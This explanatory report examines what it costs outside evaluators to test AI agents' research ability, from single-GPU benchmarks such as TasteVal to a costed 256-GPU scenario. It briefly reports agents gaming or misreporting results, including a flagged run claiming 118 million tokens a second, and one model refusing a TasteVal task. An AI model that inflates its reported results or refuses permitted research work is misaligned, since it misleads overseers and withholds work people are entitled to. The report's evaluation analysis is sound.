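# Compute and access barriers to large-scale outside tests of AI research ability

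## What a test of AI research ability is, and who runs one from outside

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use AI to do that work. A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI can give a coding job or a small experiment to an AI agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command shell, a code editor and the specialised chips used to train AI models. An AI research evaluation tests how well an agent does this kind of work. The tester gives the agent a problem from machine-learning research or engineering, limits its time and hardware, and scores the result.

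*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. Existing benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test tasks, mostly cover software engineering and seldom test the choice of ideas. Chan and colleagues also doubt that a benchmark score translates directly into faster research, because practical frictions arise when people use an agent for real work. A test therefore measures what an agent can do under test conditions, and measuring the share of a company's research that agents actually do requires separate evidence.

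### Counting compute

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. A node is one server, usually with eight GPUs. A multi-node cluster connects many nodes with a fast network so they can train one model together.

People in the field count compute in H100-hours, where one H100-hour is one H100 in use for one hour. An agent that uses a node of 8 H100s for 8 hours has used 8 × 8 = 64 H100-hours. Running one H100 for 64 hours or 64 H100s for one hour uses the same amount.

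Two tests with the same total GPU-hours aren't necessarily equivalent, though. With one GPU for 64 hours, an agent can run an experiment, use the result to choose the next one, and repeat this many times. With 64 GPUs for one hour, it can try many things at once but has almost no chance to react to the results. A model too big for one GPU's memory also needs, in practice, several GPUs at once, however long the test runs.

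### One run, step by step

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a recent test in enough detail to follow a run from start to finish. Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, set out to measure how well a model chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them when the problem is fixed, which is part of what researchers call taste.

A TasteVal run starts with one of eight tasks, on subjects such as curating training data, training small language models from scratch and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret because a model could repeat a solution that appeared in its training data. They include a task only if a human expert can get far beyond a weak starting solution with one H100 in 40 hours or less. The hardware limit therefore excludes any research problem that needs a cluster.

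A test also includes an agent and its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. In most tests one agent does everything, but Jaffe and Sherburn split the job between two. The model under test, which they call the Researcher, describes experiments in words and reads the reports. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code. The Coder is always the same model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so differences in score should mostly reflect the quality of the experiments rather than programming skill. Other models read the messages between the two and enforce the rules.

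The run ends after 40 H100-hours on a single H100 or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first. Only time when the GPU is busy counts toward the first limit, so the agent can think without using up its GPU hours. The agent has to train models to get its score, so the test can't be run without spending GPU time on training. Tests with this property are training-in-the-loop tests, and they are the ones for which compute is a real obstacle.

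Scoring uses two sets of held-back data. After each experiment, the Researcher gets a score on a validation set, which it can use to guide its work. The final result comes from a separate test set whose scores it never receives, because an agent that keeps adjusting its work to a visible score will end up with an inflated one. Jaffe and Sherburn then put every result on a common scale, with 0 for the weak starting solution and 1 for the best human attempt.

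Their main measure, however, is the compute multiplier, which compares how much GPU time the agent and the human needed to reach the same score. If the human used all 40 hours to reach a score that the agent reached in 20, the agent's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the agent used all 40 hours to reach a score that the human reached in 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

The same runs of the same models give different rates of progress depending on the measure. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. Their final score, regardless of compute, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant sign of speeding up.

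One run is weak evidence, since an agent may get lucky or pursue an approach that fails. Testers therefore repeat each run and call the repeats seeds. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models with six seeds per task, which makes 48 runs and up to 48 × 40 = 1,920 H100-hours per model. Even with these repeats, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, got a multiplier of 2.30 with a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1.15 to 4.37. Most of that width comes from the tasks, because one model's multipliers on two tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. More seeds would narrow the interval only a little. More tasks would narrow it further, but each took about 30 hours to design and build and needs its own human experts.

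Those experts supply the human baseline, which is how well skilled people do under the same limits. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder, H100 and 40 hours, and without AI help in designing experiments. Each had between 4 and 16 paid hours beforehand to read up on the field. The best attempt on each task became the baseline. So "better than the expert" here means better than the best of a few people on a given task, and a stronger group would have lowered every model's multiplier.

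The scaffold can also affect the score. When Jaffe and Sherburn kept an older model, Opus 5.0, from sitting idle while its experiments ran, its compute efficiency was 1.38 times as high, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. Their split between Researcher and Coder doesn't seem to have lowered scores. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 with the split and 0.80 working alone, a difference well within the noise.

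### Why anyone wants the score

The large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie stronger precautions to particular capabilities. Automated AI research is one of the capabilities they track. Anthropic tracks it out of concern that fast progress in AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers in its framework, such as help with biological weapons.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Anthropic defines double the rate as two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year brings 3 times the training compute and 3 times the algorithmic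 efficiency, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and a year at double the rate would bring 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

It is hard to decide whether a company has reached such a line. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. In November the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this claim on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, and that outsiders can't see enough of the forecasts to judge them.

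OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, lists AI self-improvement as one of three tracked categories. According to the forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the "Critical" level requires a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months, and self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI reported no external evaluators when it released GPT-5.5. The wording may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI wrote that AI which improves itself with full autonomy "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports. Such a promise is useful only if someone can tell how close AI is to improving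 itself with full autonomy.

Forecasters also need the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a quantitative model of how AI progress might speed up further AI progress. The model's probability that improving research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. They rightly call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that taste grows as fast in frontier research as it does in research on one H100, which nobody outside the developers has been able to check.

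### Who tests from outside

A third-party evaluator is a tester other than the model's developer. The case for having one is partly that developers have a conflict of interest in testing their own models, and partly that outsiders can see little of the developers' work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the second point in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that most of the research happens within the companies, so observers and policymakers struggle to tell how fast it is going.

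University groups build many of the public benchmarks. In 2023, for example, researchers at Stanford published MLAgentBench, an early set of machine-learning tasks for agents. Academics mostly test models that anyone can use.

The best-known nonprofit is METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, in Berkeley, California. It tests models and has begun to study the companies too. Anthropic gave it access to internal data and let it interview staff, which led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Apollo Research is another specialist evaluator. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that a badly behaved model can do damage during training or internal tests, long before its public release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

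Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, examines new models from the large developers, in some cases before release. Commercial firms also build and run tests for clients. One is EquiStamp, whose chief executive told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark.

Nearly all of these testers, whatever their legal form, depend on two separate supplies of compute. The model under test usually stays on its developer's servers, and the evaluator sends it requests through an API, the interface that the developer provides for other people's software. The experiments that the agent designs run on separate GPUs, which the evaluator has to own, rent or borrow. An evaluator may have early model access or enough GPUs but not both, and a serious test of research ability needs both at once,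 during the days or weeks before release when the developer lets outsiders in.

### The gap in scale

The outside tests published so far mostly give an agent between one and eight GPUs for some hours or days, while developers train their frontier models on thousands of GPUs over weeks. Some of a researcher's work exists only at the larger scale. Chan and colleagues mention spreading experiments efficiently over many machines, watching for signs of failure, and stepping in during a big training run, and an agent with a single H100 does none of this. Jaffe and Sherburn think their single-GPU test may overstate how good the models are at frontier research. They think it may also understate how fast the models are improving, since real laboratories run many experiments in parallel and agents may be getting better at that more quickly. A test on a cluster could show which effect is larger, but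 an outside evaluator would first need access to one.

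## What current tests cost to run

Testing one model's research ability on a single GPU can cost less than $100 or more than $13,000. The evaluator may have to pay for GPU time to run the agent's experiments, for the text the agent reads and writes, for grading, and for people to supply a human baseline. Developers charge for the text by the token, which is a small chunk of text. Grading may require a second AI model or another training run. Repeating a test multiplies the cost of GPU time, tokens and grading, but one human baseline can be reused for every later model.

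Many of the public figures come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The article prices an H100-hour at $2.50 and an hour on an A10, an older and weaker Nvidia chip, at $1.50. Rental prices change, so GPU-hours are a more reliable guide than the dollar figures.

### GPU time

Two tests from 2024 are out of date as measures of what models can do, but later tests still give agents a fixed number of hours on fixed hardware. METR's RE-Bench gives an agent eight hours in each of seven research-engineering environments, with between one and six H100s. One run through all seven therefore takes between 7 × 8 × 1 = 56 and 7 × 8 × 6 = 336 H100-hours, or $140 to $840 at $2.50 per H100-hour. The actual total is between these bounds because the environments provide different numbers of GPUs. These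 figures exclude the cost of tokens.

OpenAI's MLE-bench contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. The agent gets one A10 GPU for 24 hours in each competition. Running every competition once takes 75 × 24 = 1,800 GPU-hours, which costs $2,700.

Newer tests mostly keep to one GPU. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses five papers that won special recognition at conferences in 2025. It removes each paper's new method from its code and tests whether agents can beat the older methods that remain. The selection started from 1,387 candidate papers and excluded any that needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, an amount that a single ordinary card can supply.

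Published figures for this test differ. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts a full evaluation at 5 tasks × 24 hours × 3 seeds = 360 GPU-hours, costing $540 to $1,260. But Garikaparthi and colleagues capped each of their 15 main runs at 12 hours and $10 of tokens, for a total of at most 180 GPU-hours. They gave the best main run on each task another 12 hours and $10, which adds at most 60 GPU-hours. The 24-hour limit, with $20 of tokens, applied to Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. So the article's figure comes from applying the longest limit in the study to every run. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the main runs cost at most $270 for the GPU and $150 for tokens, or $420 in all.

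The extra 12 hours did not improve the result. The main agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, stopped improving after about nine hours and spent the rest on retries and debugging. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), from researchers in Tübingen, reports a similar result. It gives an agent two hours on one H100 to make a language model answer requests faster. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 reached an average speed-up of 3.37 times in that time. When it had eight hours, which quadrupled the GPU bill, it reached 3.24 times.

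Short runs therefore missed little of the progress 2025 models could make, but they probably miss more with current models. In TasteVal, only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after the 30th GPU-hour, compared with 43% of runs by Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026. If this trend continues, tests with a short fixed limit will increasingly cut agents off while they are still making progress, and a fair test will need more GPU-hours per run.

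### Tokens

On several of these tests, tokens cost as much as the GPU or more. *INFERENCEBENCH* gives the clearest breakdown. Evaluating one agent takes 12 two-hour runs (4 scenarios × 3 seeds), or 24 H100-hours, which cost $47.76 at an assumed $1.99 an hour. Token costs per agent ranged from $24 for GPT-5.2 to $1,597 for Opus 4.7, which came 13th of 15. Testing all 15 agents cost about $3,700, of which GPU time was only about $700.

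The older tests look similar once token costs are included. One seed of MLE-bench with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, costs about $5,500, about half of it for tokens. For RE-Bench, Garikaparthi and colleagues list a budget of about $123. This probably covers one attempt at one task, since their figure for another test, PaperBench, matches the cost of a single attempt at a single task. Seven attempts would then add about $860 in tokens and bring the total for one pass to roughly $1,000 to $1,700.

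GPU time looks cheap in these tests because their designers chose tasks that need a few GPUs at most. It would be a much larger share of the cost if each run needed a cluster.

Token costs also depend heavily on reasoning effort. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents four hours on one B300, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research codebases. With OpenAI's models, going from the lowest reasoning effort to the highest raised the median token cost per task from $1.69 to $34.60 and roughly doubled the average score. Across different models, though, spending predicted scores poorly. Anthropic's Opus 5 at medium effort scored highest and cost $166 for all ten tasks. The most expensive entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, cost $626 and scored lower.

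Some of the token bill is waste. In early experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn changed their scaffold slightly so that the model's provider could reuse text it had already processed, a technique called prompt caching. The Researcher's token bill fell to about a fifth with no change in performance, so an evaluator without the engineering skill to do this pays more for the same result.

A research test can also avoid GPUs altogether. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents three hours to design a cheap test that would score and rank models as 14 established benchmarks do. The agent tries out its questions by calling other companies' models, so its budget is for tokens, with $100 for its own work and $100 for pilot tests. Running the finished test on 13 models can cost up to another $120, so one attempt costs at most $320. Designing tests is part of AI research, but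 an agent can do well at it without knowing how to train a model.

### Grading

Running PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, can cost far more in tokens than in GPU time. The agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with one A10 GPU for 12 hours on each. At $1.50 an hour, the GPU time costs $360 in total. With o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent, tokens cost about $400 a paper, or $8,000 for all 20.

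A second model then grades the results against 8,316 criteria. With o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, as the judge, grading costs $66 a paper, or $1,320 for all 20. Including the agent's own tokens, a full evaluation costs about $9,500, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in total, which is twice the cost of the agent's tokens. OpenAI also made a variant that skips running the code, which costs about $4,200 but measures less.

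When a test asks an agent to develop a training method, grading also takes GPUs. After the agent's four hours on a task, Chi and colleagues rerun its code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model. Eight of the ten tasks involve training, so grading one agent can take 8 × 12 = 96 GPU-hours, compared with 10 × 4 = 40 for the agent's own attempts. They tested 29 combinations of model and settings and report spending $5,334 on the whole study, but that figure covers only the agents' tokens.

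A cap on grading costs can change the result. Zhang and colleagues allowed $120 for grading, but a test designed by Anthropic's Fable 5 used that up before all 13 models had finished, so 19 of its 39 scores were missing.

Graders also have to look for cheating, since an agent can raise its score without doing the task. In *INFERENCEBENCH*, an AI judge inspected the records of 180 runs and flagged 11. One flagged agent had reported a speed of 118 million tokens a second. A manual check of 50 runs then found one violation that the judge had missed.

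### Human baselines, and TasteVal's bill in full

People cost far more per attempt than agents do. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gives the most complete recent cost figures. Its best model, Opus 5.5, cost an average of $282 a run, including GPU time and the tokens used by the Coder and the monitoring models. An expert's run cost $9,123, more than 30 times as much. Most of that was pay at $119 an hour, which suggests about 75 hours of work per run. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the human baseline cost about $219,000 (24 × $9,123), or about $11,000 for each of the 20 models in the study. The cost per model falls as evaluators test more models against the same baseline.

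Testing one model on 8 tasks with 6 seeds each costs $13,536 at Opus 5.5's price of $282 per run. Testing Opus 5.5 itself cost $11,844, because it refused one of the tasks, which left 42 runs.

At $2.50 an hour, a run that uses all its 40 H100-hours costs $100 in GPU time, which leaves about $182 for tokens. An evaluator who rents the GPU could easily pay more for GPU time, since a run may last up to 120 hours and renting an H100 for that long costs $300.

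Separating the Researcher from the Coder also raises the token cost, from $101 a run with Opus 4.8 doing both jobs to $190 with the split. Over 48 runs, that adds 48 × $89 = $4,272 per model. The split barely changed the scores, so an evaluator with little money could reasonably skip it, but the result would then partly reflect programming skill.

TasteVal is still a small-scale test at this price, and Jaffe and Sherburn list other ways in which their tasks are easier than real research. Real research seldom comes with a ready-made score, but each TasteVal task has a clear one that usually takes under ten minutes to compute. When they hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is large, but with so few tasks it isn't statistically significant.

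They also had a model sort 540 of the agents' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so 40 hours on one GPU may be too little for agents or people to invent something new.

The difference in spending may bias the comparison the other way, against the agents. They spent about a thirtieth of what the experts cost, and Jaffe and Sherburn think the agents could do significantly better with equal budgets. Their data give some support for this, since keeping Opus 5.0 busy during its experiments may have made it more efficient and came with 53% higher costs. They did not test equal budgets, which would cost $437,904 for one model (48 runs at $9,123 each).

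The table gives the cost of one full evaluation of one model or agent. The totals cover different things, so only those with the same entry in the last column are comparable.

| Test | Hardware and time per attempt | Attempts | GPU-hours | Cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (2024) | 1–6 H100s, 8 hours | 7 tasks, once each | 56–336 | $140–$840 | GPU time |
| MLE-bench (2024) | One A10, 24 hours | 75 tasks, once each | 1,800 | About $5,500 | GPU time, tokens |
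| PaperBench (2025) | One A10, 12 hours | 20 tasks, once each | 240 | About $9,500 | GPU time, tokens, grading |
| ResearchGym (2026) | One A100, 12 hours | 5 tasks, 3 seeds | Up to 180 | Up to about $420 | GPU time, tokens |
| *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) | One H100, 2 hours | 4 tasks, 3 seeds | 24 | $72–$1,645 | GPU time, tokens |
| AI4AI-Bench (August 2026) | One B300, 4 hours, then up to 12 for grading | 10 tasks, once each | 40, plus up to about 96 for grading | $4–$626 | Tokens |
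| EvalResearchBench (October 2026) | No GPU, 3 hours | One | None | Up to $320 | Tokens, grading |
| TasteVal (October 2026) | One H100, 40 GPU-hours | 8 tasks, 6 seeds | 1,920 | $13,536 | GPU time, tokens |

### Why repeated runs multiply the bill

The cost of a test is the number of tasks times the number of seeds times the cost of a run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs agents under common conditions on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Testing nine models once on each benchmark took 21,730 attempts at individual tasks and cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt on average. Eight repeats would bring the total to about $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Eight repeats of PaperBench at $9,500 each would cost $76,000 for a single agent. Comparing six models on MLE-bench with three seeds each would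 cost about $100,000.

Evaluators pay this because a single run can mislead. On a ResearchGym task to find better ways of explaining a model's predictions about time series, one GPT-5 run scored 0.589, beating the published paper's 0.463. But the average over three runs was 0.329, worse than the 0.448 of the older method the agent was given at the start. An evaluator who paid for only one run could have reported that GPT-5 beat the published research or that it did worse than the method it started with, depending on which run they got.

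The same problem appears in *INFERENCEBENCH*, where 63 of 180 runs ended without a valid result. In two of its four scenarios, 8 of the 15 agents moved up or down by about half the ranking or more from one seed to another.

Repeated runs also measure how reliable an agent is. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% for a single run to 25% if it has to succeed in all eight runs. If the agent had the same 60% chance on every task, it would succeed in all eight runs on only about 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸). The actual figure is much higher because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally, a difference that a single run of each task can't show.

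Some recent tests do not repeat runs. Chi and colleagues ran each of their 29 combinations once per task, and Zhang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt. Their results are still useful for spotting large differences and common failures, but they are weak evidence that one model is slightly better than another.

The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so eight runs cost eight times as much as one but cut the error by a factor of only about 2.8. The agents face the same tradeoff inside a test, where each repeat of an experiment uses up GPU-hours. The strongest human experts in TasteVal measured early on how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment with a different seed.

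More runs per task also can't make up for having too few tasks. Six more seeds per task in TasteVal would cost another $13,536 for a model at Opus 5.5's price, and adding a ninth task would help more. At least two experts would have to attempt the new task first, which would cost $18,246 or more, but six runs on it would then add only 6 × $282 = $1,692 for each model at that price.

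## What a test at the scale of frontier development would cost

Developers spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs that produce their released models. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's split with those of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs, mostly from the amount of calculation each model needed and an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

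The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu can't tell how much went to experiments alone, or how big those experiments were. Their figures are also rough, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without one model family whose training cost they had to guess. But all three companies spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs, so a realistic test should imitate the experiments.

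Those experiments run on large clusters. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, and leading developers have built bigger clusters since. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the GPU-management software company Lablup, describes a smaller cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, a newer chip than the H100, on which a group of companies trained a model with 102 billion parameters. Developers don't publish the sizes of their experiments, but trying out an idea takes fewer GPUs than a final training run, so the example below assumes 256.

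### The cost formula

The cost of testing one model is:

**Cost = K × S × (G × H × p + T) + K × A × (G × H × p + W) + I + E**

The first term is for the agent's runs and the second is for the human baseline. The letters stand for:

- K, the number of tasks, and S, the number of seeds per task
- G, the GPUs reserved for each run; H, the hours for which the evaluator reserves them; and p, the price of a GPU-hour
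- T, the tokens for one run, including those of any model that grades or monitors it
- A, the number of human attempts per task, and W, the pay for one attempt
- I, GPU time that belongs to no run, such as spare machines and rehearsals
- E, the engineers who prepare the cluster and keep it working

H counts reserved hours because the owner of a GPU charges for it whether or not it is busy. TasteVal counts only busy time toward its limit, which is affordable with a single GPU. But 256 idle H100s cost $640 an hour at $2.50 each, so an evaluator using that many has to count the time they sit idle while the agent thinks.

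### An illustration with 256 GPUs

Suppose an evaluator keeps TasteVal's 8 tasks and 6 seeds but gives each run 256 H100s, or 32 nodes, for 72 hours. At $2.50 per H100-hour:

- One run uses 256 × 72 = 18,432 H100-hours and costs $46,080.
- The 48 runs for one model cost 48 × $46,080 = $2,211,840.
- Two human attempts per task cost another 16 × $46,080 = $737,280, before anyone is paid.

The figure for people is probably too low. In three days, an expert working eight hours a day works about 24 hours, while the agent works all 72. If the experts also get 72 hours of work, each attempt occupies the cluster for nine days, or 216 hours. The 16 attempts then cost $2,211,840 in GPU time, as much as all the agent's runs.

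Time limits the test as much as money does. A single cluster of 256 GPUs would take 144 days to complete the agent's 48 three-day runs. Doing them all at once would take 12,288 GPUs, three quarters of the most that Meta used for Llama 3. If the developer gives the evaluator two weeks, each cluster can complete four runs in sequence, so the test needs 12 clusters, or 3,072 GPUs. All three schedules use the same number of GPU-hours.

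These sums are small for a big developer. The $2.2 million is about 0.05% of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute other than final runs in 2024. For MiniMax, it would be about 2% of the equivalent figure.

### What H100s actually cost

The $2.50 price is a little low. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, the 48 runs would cost $2.4 million and $3.1 million, respectively.

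A guaranteed block of connected machines costs more. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out such blocks for fixed periods. Its price list, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, gave $5.19 per H100-hour in most US regions before an update due in October 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated 11 October 2026) gives $5.97. A worked example on AWS's page, for a purchase in March 2025, implies $3.93, so the price rose by about half in a year and a half. At $5.97, one run costs about $110,000 and the 48 runs cost $5.3 million.

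Older chips usually get cheaper, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% increase in H100 rental prices and a run on GPUs at cloud providers. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were paying up to twice their original rate. She also said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). In the formula, p is therefore rising while the token price used in T is falling.

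### Tokens at one GPU, GPUs at 256

Tokens are often the biggest expense in today's small tests, but their share shrinks as the cluster grows. The table assumes 72-hour runs, $2.50 per GPU-hour and a high token bill. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 used $1,597 of tokens in 24 hours of runs on *INFERENCEBENCH*, or about $67 an hour. Over 72 hours, that comes to $4,791.

| GPUs per run | GPU time per run | Tokens per run | Tokens as a share of the run | 48 runs |
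|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 | $4,791 | 96% | $0.24 million |
| 8 | $1,440 | $4,791 | 77% | $0.30 million |
| 64 | $11,520 | $4,791 | 29% | $0.78 million |
| 256 | $46,080 | $4,791 | 9% | $2.44 million |
| 1,024 | $184,320 | $4,791 | 3% | $9.08 million |

The agent would have to spend $640 an hour on tokens, nearly ten times Opus 4.7's rate, for them to cost as much as 256 GPUs. It might spend that much if it split the work among many copies of itself.

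Tokens can also be a tiny expense on a small machine if the agent starts long jobs and waits. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) describes a 19-hour run on four GPUs that used about $2 of tokens and $520 of GPU time at cloud prices. The token share of the cost depends on how many GPU-hours the agent uses per decision.

The number of runs affects the bill as much as the size of the cluster. Halving the seeds from six to three saves $1.1 million. Most of the uncertainty in TasteVal came from having few tasks, so an evaluator might prefer 24 tasks with two seeds each, which is also 48 runs. But the human baseline would then need 48 attempts instead of 16, raising its GPU bill from $0.74 million to $2.2 million. On 256 GPUs, the main cost of an extra task is the compute the experts use, rather than their pay as on one GPU.

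### Reserved blocks, spare machines and failures

A training job on 256 GPUs needs all 32 nodes at once. Each GPU works on its own part of the data, and the GPUs combine their results at every step, so one slow or broken node holds up all the others. According to *Capacity Blocks for ML*, AWS places the nodes in a reserved block close together so that data moves between them quickly.

Customers can book an EC2 Capacity Block for between one day and several weeks, up to eight weeks ahead, and they pay up front, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. An outside evaluator therefore has to guess when the model will be ready. If the developer delays the model by a week, the evaluator will have paid for machines with nothing to test on them.

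Lablup describes interruptions to training on a 63-node cluster, with 60 nodes in use and three spares. In 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, or about one every 56 hours, some because operators stopped them and others because of faults. Each interruption lost an average of about an hour of work since the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's state. Reloading a checkpoint typically took another 31 minutes.

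Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, on a much larger cluster. If interruptions are proportional to the number of GPUs, a 256-GPU cluster would have one about every 105 hours at Lablup's rate and every 198 hours at Meta's. A 72-hour run would then have a 30% to 50% chance of at least one interruption. These estimates are rough because the chips and software differ.

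An interruption that loses an hour and a half costs only about $960 in this example. The effect on the score is a bigger problem, because one seed may lose half a day to a broken machine while another has no trouble. The evaluator can stop the clock during repairs, but handling failures is part of running large experiments, so leaving the clock running is more realistic. Doing so also makes the scores noisier, so the test needs more runs to reach the same precision.

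Some problems don't show up on a few machines. In Lablup's cluster, loading the data at the start of training took more than eight hours when it should have taken minutes. Earlier tests on two to four nodes had shown no major problem, and each node's traffic looked normal on its own. Staff from several companies compared their measurements and found that 60 nodes were together sending the storage system large numbers of small, scattered requests. Changes to the files and the storage system cut the start-up time to under eight minutes. In the 256-GPU example, an eight-hour stall would use up a ninth of the run and cost $5,120.

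Getting a job started can be difficult even for experts. Of 104 sessions that the operators started by hand, only 13 reached training. Automatic retries got training going in 4 of 12 sequences, and one sequence failed 30 times in a row after a successful day. An agent could easily spend its first day on a cluster trying to launch a job, a difficulty that a single-node test leaves out.

Slow machines are also hard to spot. Three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training jobs, and operators often excluded a node because they suspected it was slow. They could learn this over 73 days, but someone who rents a block for three days can't. Wu and colleagues, whom Lablup cites, found that slow machines affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed completion by about 35% on average.

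An evaluator would therefore need spare machines, engineers and a full-scale rehearsal. The next table adds their costs to the illustration. It assumes two spare nodes for every 32, roughly Lablup's proportion, a one-day rehearsal of each task, and three engineers for four weeks. The engineers and human experts earn $119 an hour, the rate TasteVal paid its experts, and each expert is paid for 72 hours.

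| Item | At $2.50 per H100-hour | At $5.97 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time for 48 agent runs | $2.21 million | $5.28 million |
| GPU time for 16 human attempts of 72 hours | $0.74 million | $1.76 million |
| Spare nodes | $0.18 million | $0.44 million |
| Rehearsals | $0.12 million | $0.29 million |
| Tokens, at the high rate | $0.23 million | $0.23 million |
| Experts' pay | $0.14 million | $0.14 million |
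| Engineers | $0.06 million | $0.06 million |
| **Total** | **$3.68 million** | **$8.20 million** |

Testing each later model would cost less, because the evaluator could reuse the baseline and perhaps the rehearsals for as long as the tasks stay secret. Engineers' pay is a small item in the table, but an evaluator still has to find people who have run a cluster this large.

### GPU time that agents waste

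Some of the reserved time will produce nothing useful. Pakhomov and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce, built ComputeWise to measure how much GPU time research agents waste. To avoid the cost of real GPUs, they simulated them by replaying recorded training jobs. Each simulated job takes as long as the original and returns the same numbers. Each of the nine tasks gives the agent a research question, scripts, data and four simulated H100s, or eight in one task. The main measure is the time an agent takes to reach a correct, supported answer, divided by the time a careful schedule would take.

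One task asks which of nine optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, is worth adopting. Half an hour of training is enough to show that eight of them can't meet the stated rule. Stopping those early and finishing the rest takes 4.0 hours. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ran all 50 training jobs to the end, gave the right answer and took 19.0 hours. Its GPUs were busy 93% of the time, so the usual measure of efficiency would not have revealed the wasted time. The task files asked for five runs of each optimizer, which partly excuses the agent. But even starting all of those runs and stopping each one once the result was clear would have taken only 6.5 hours.

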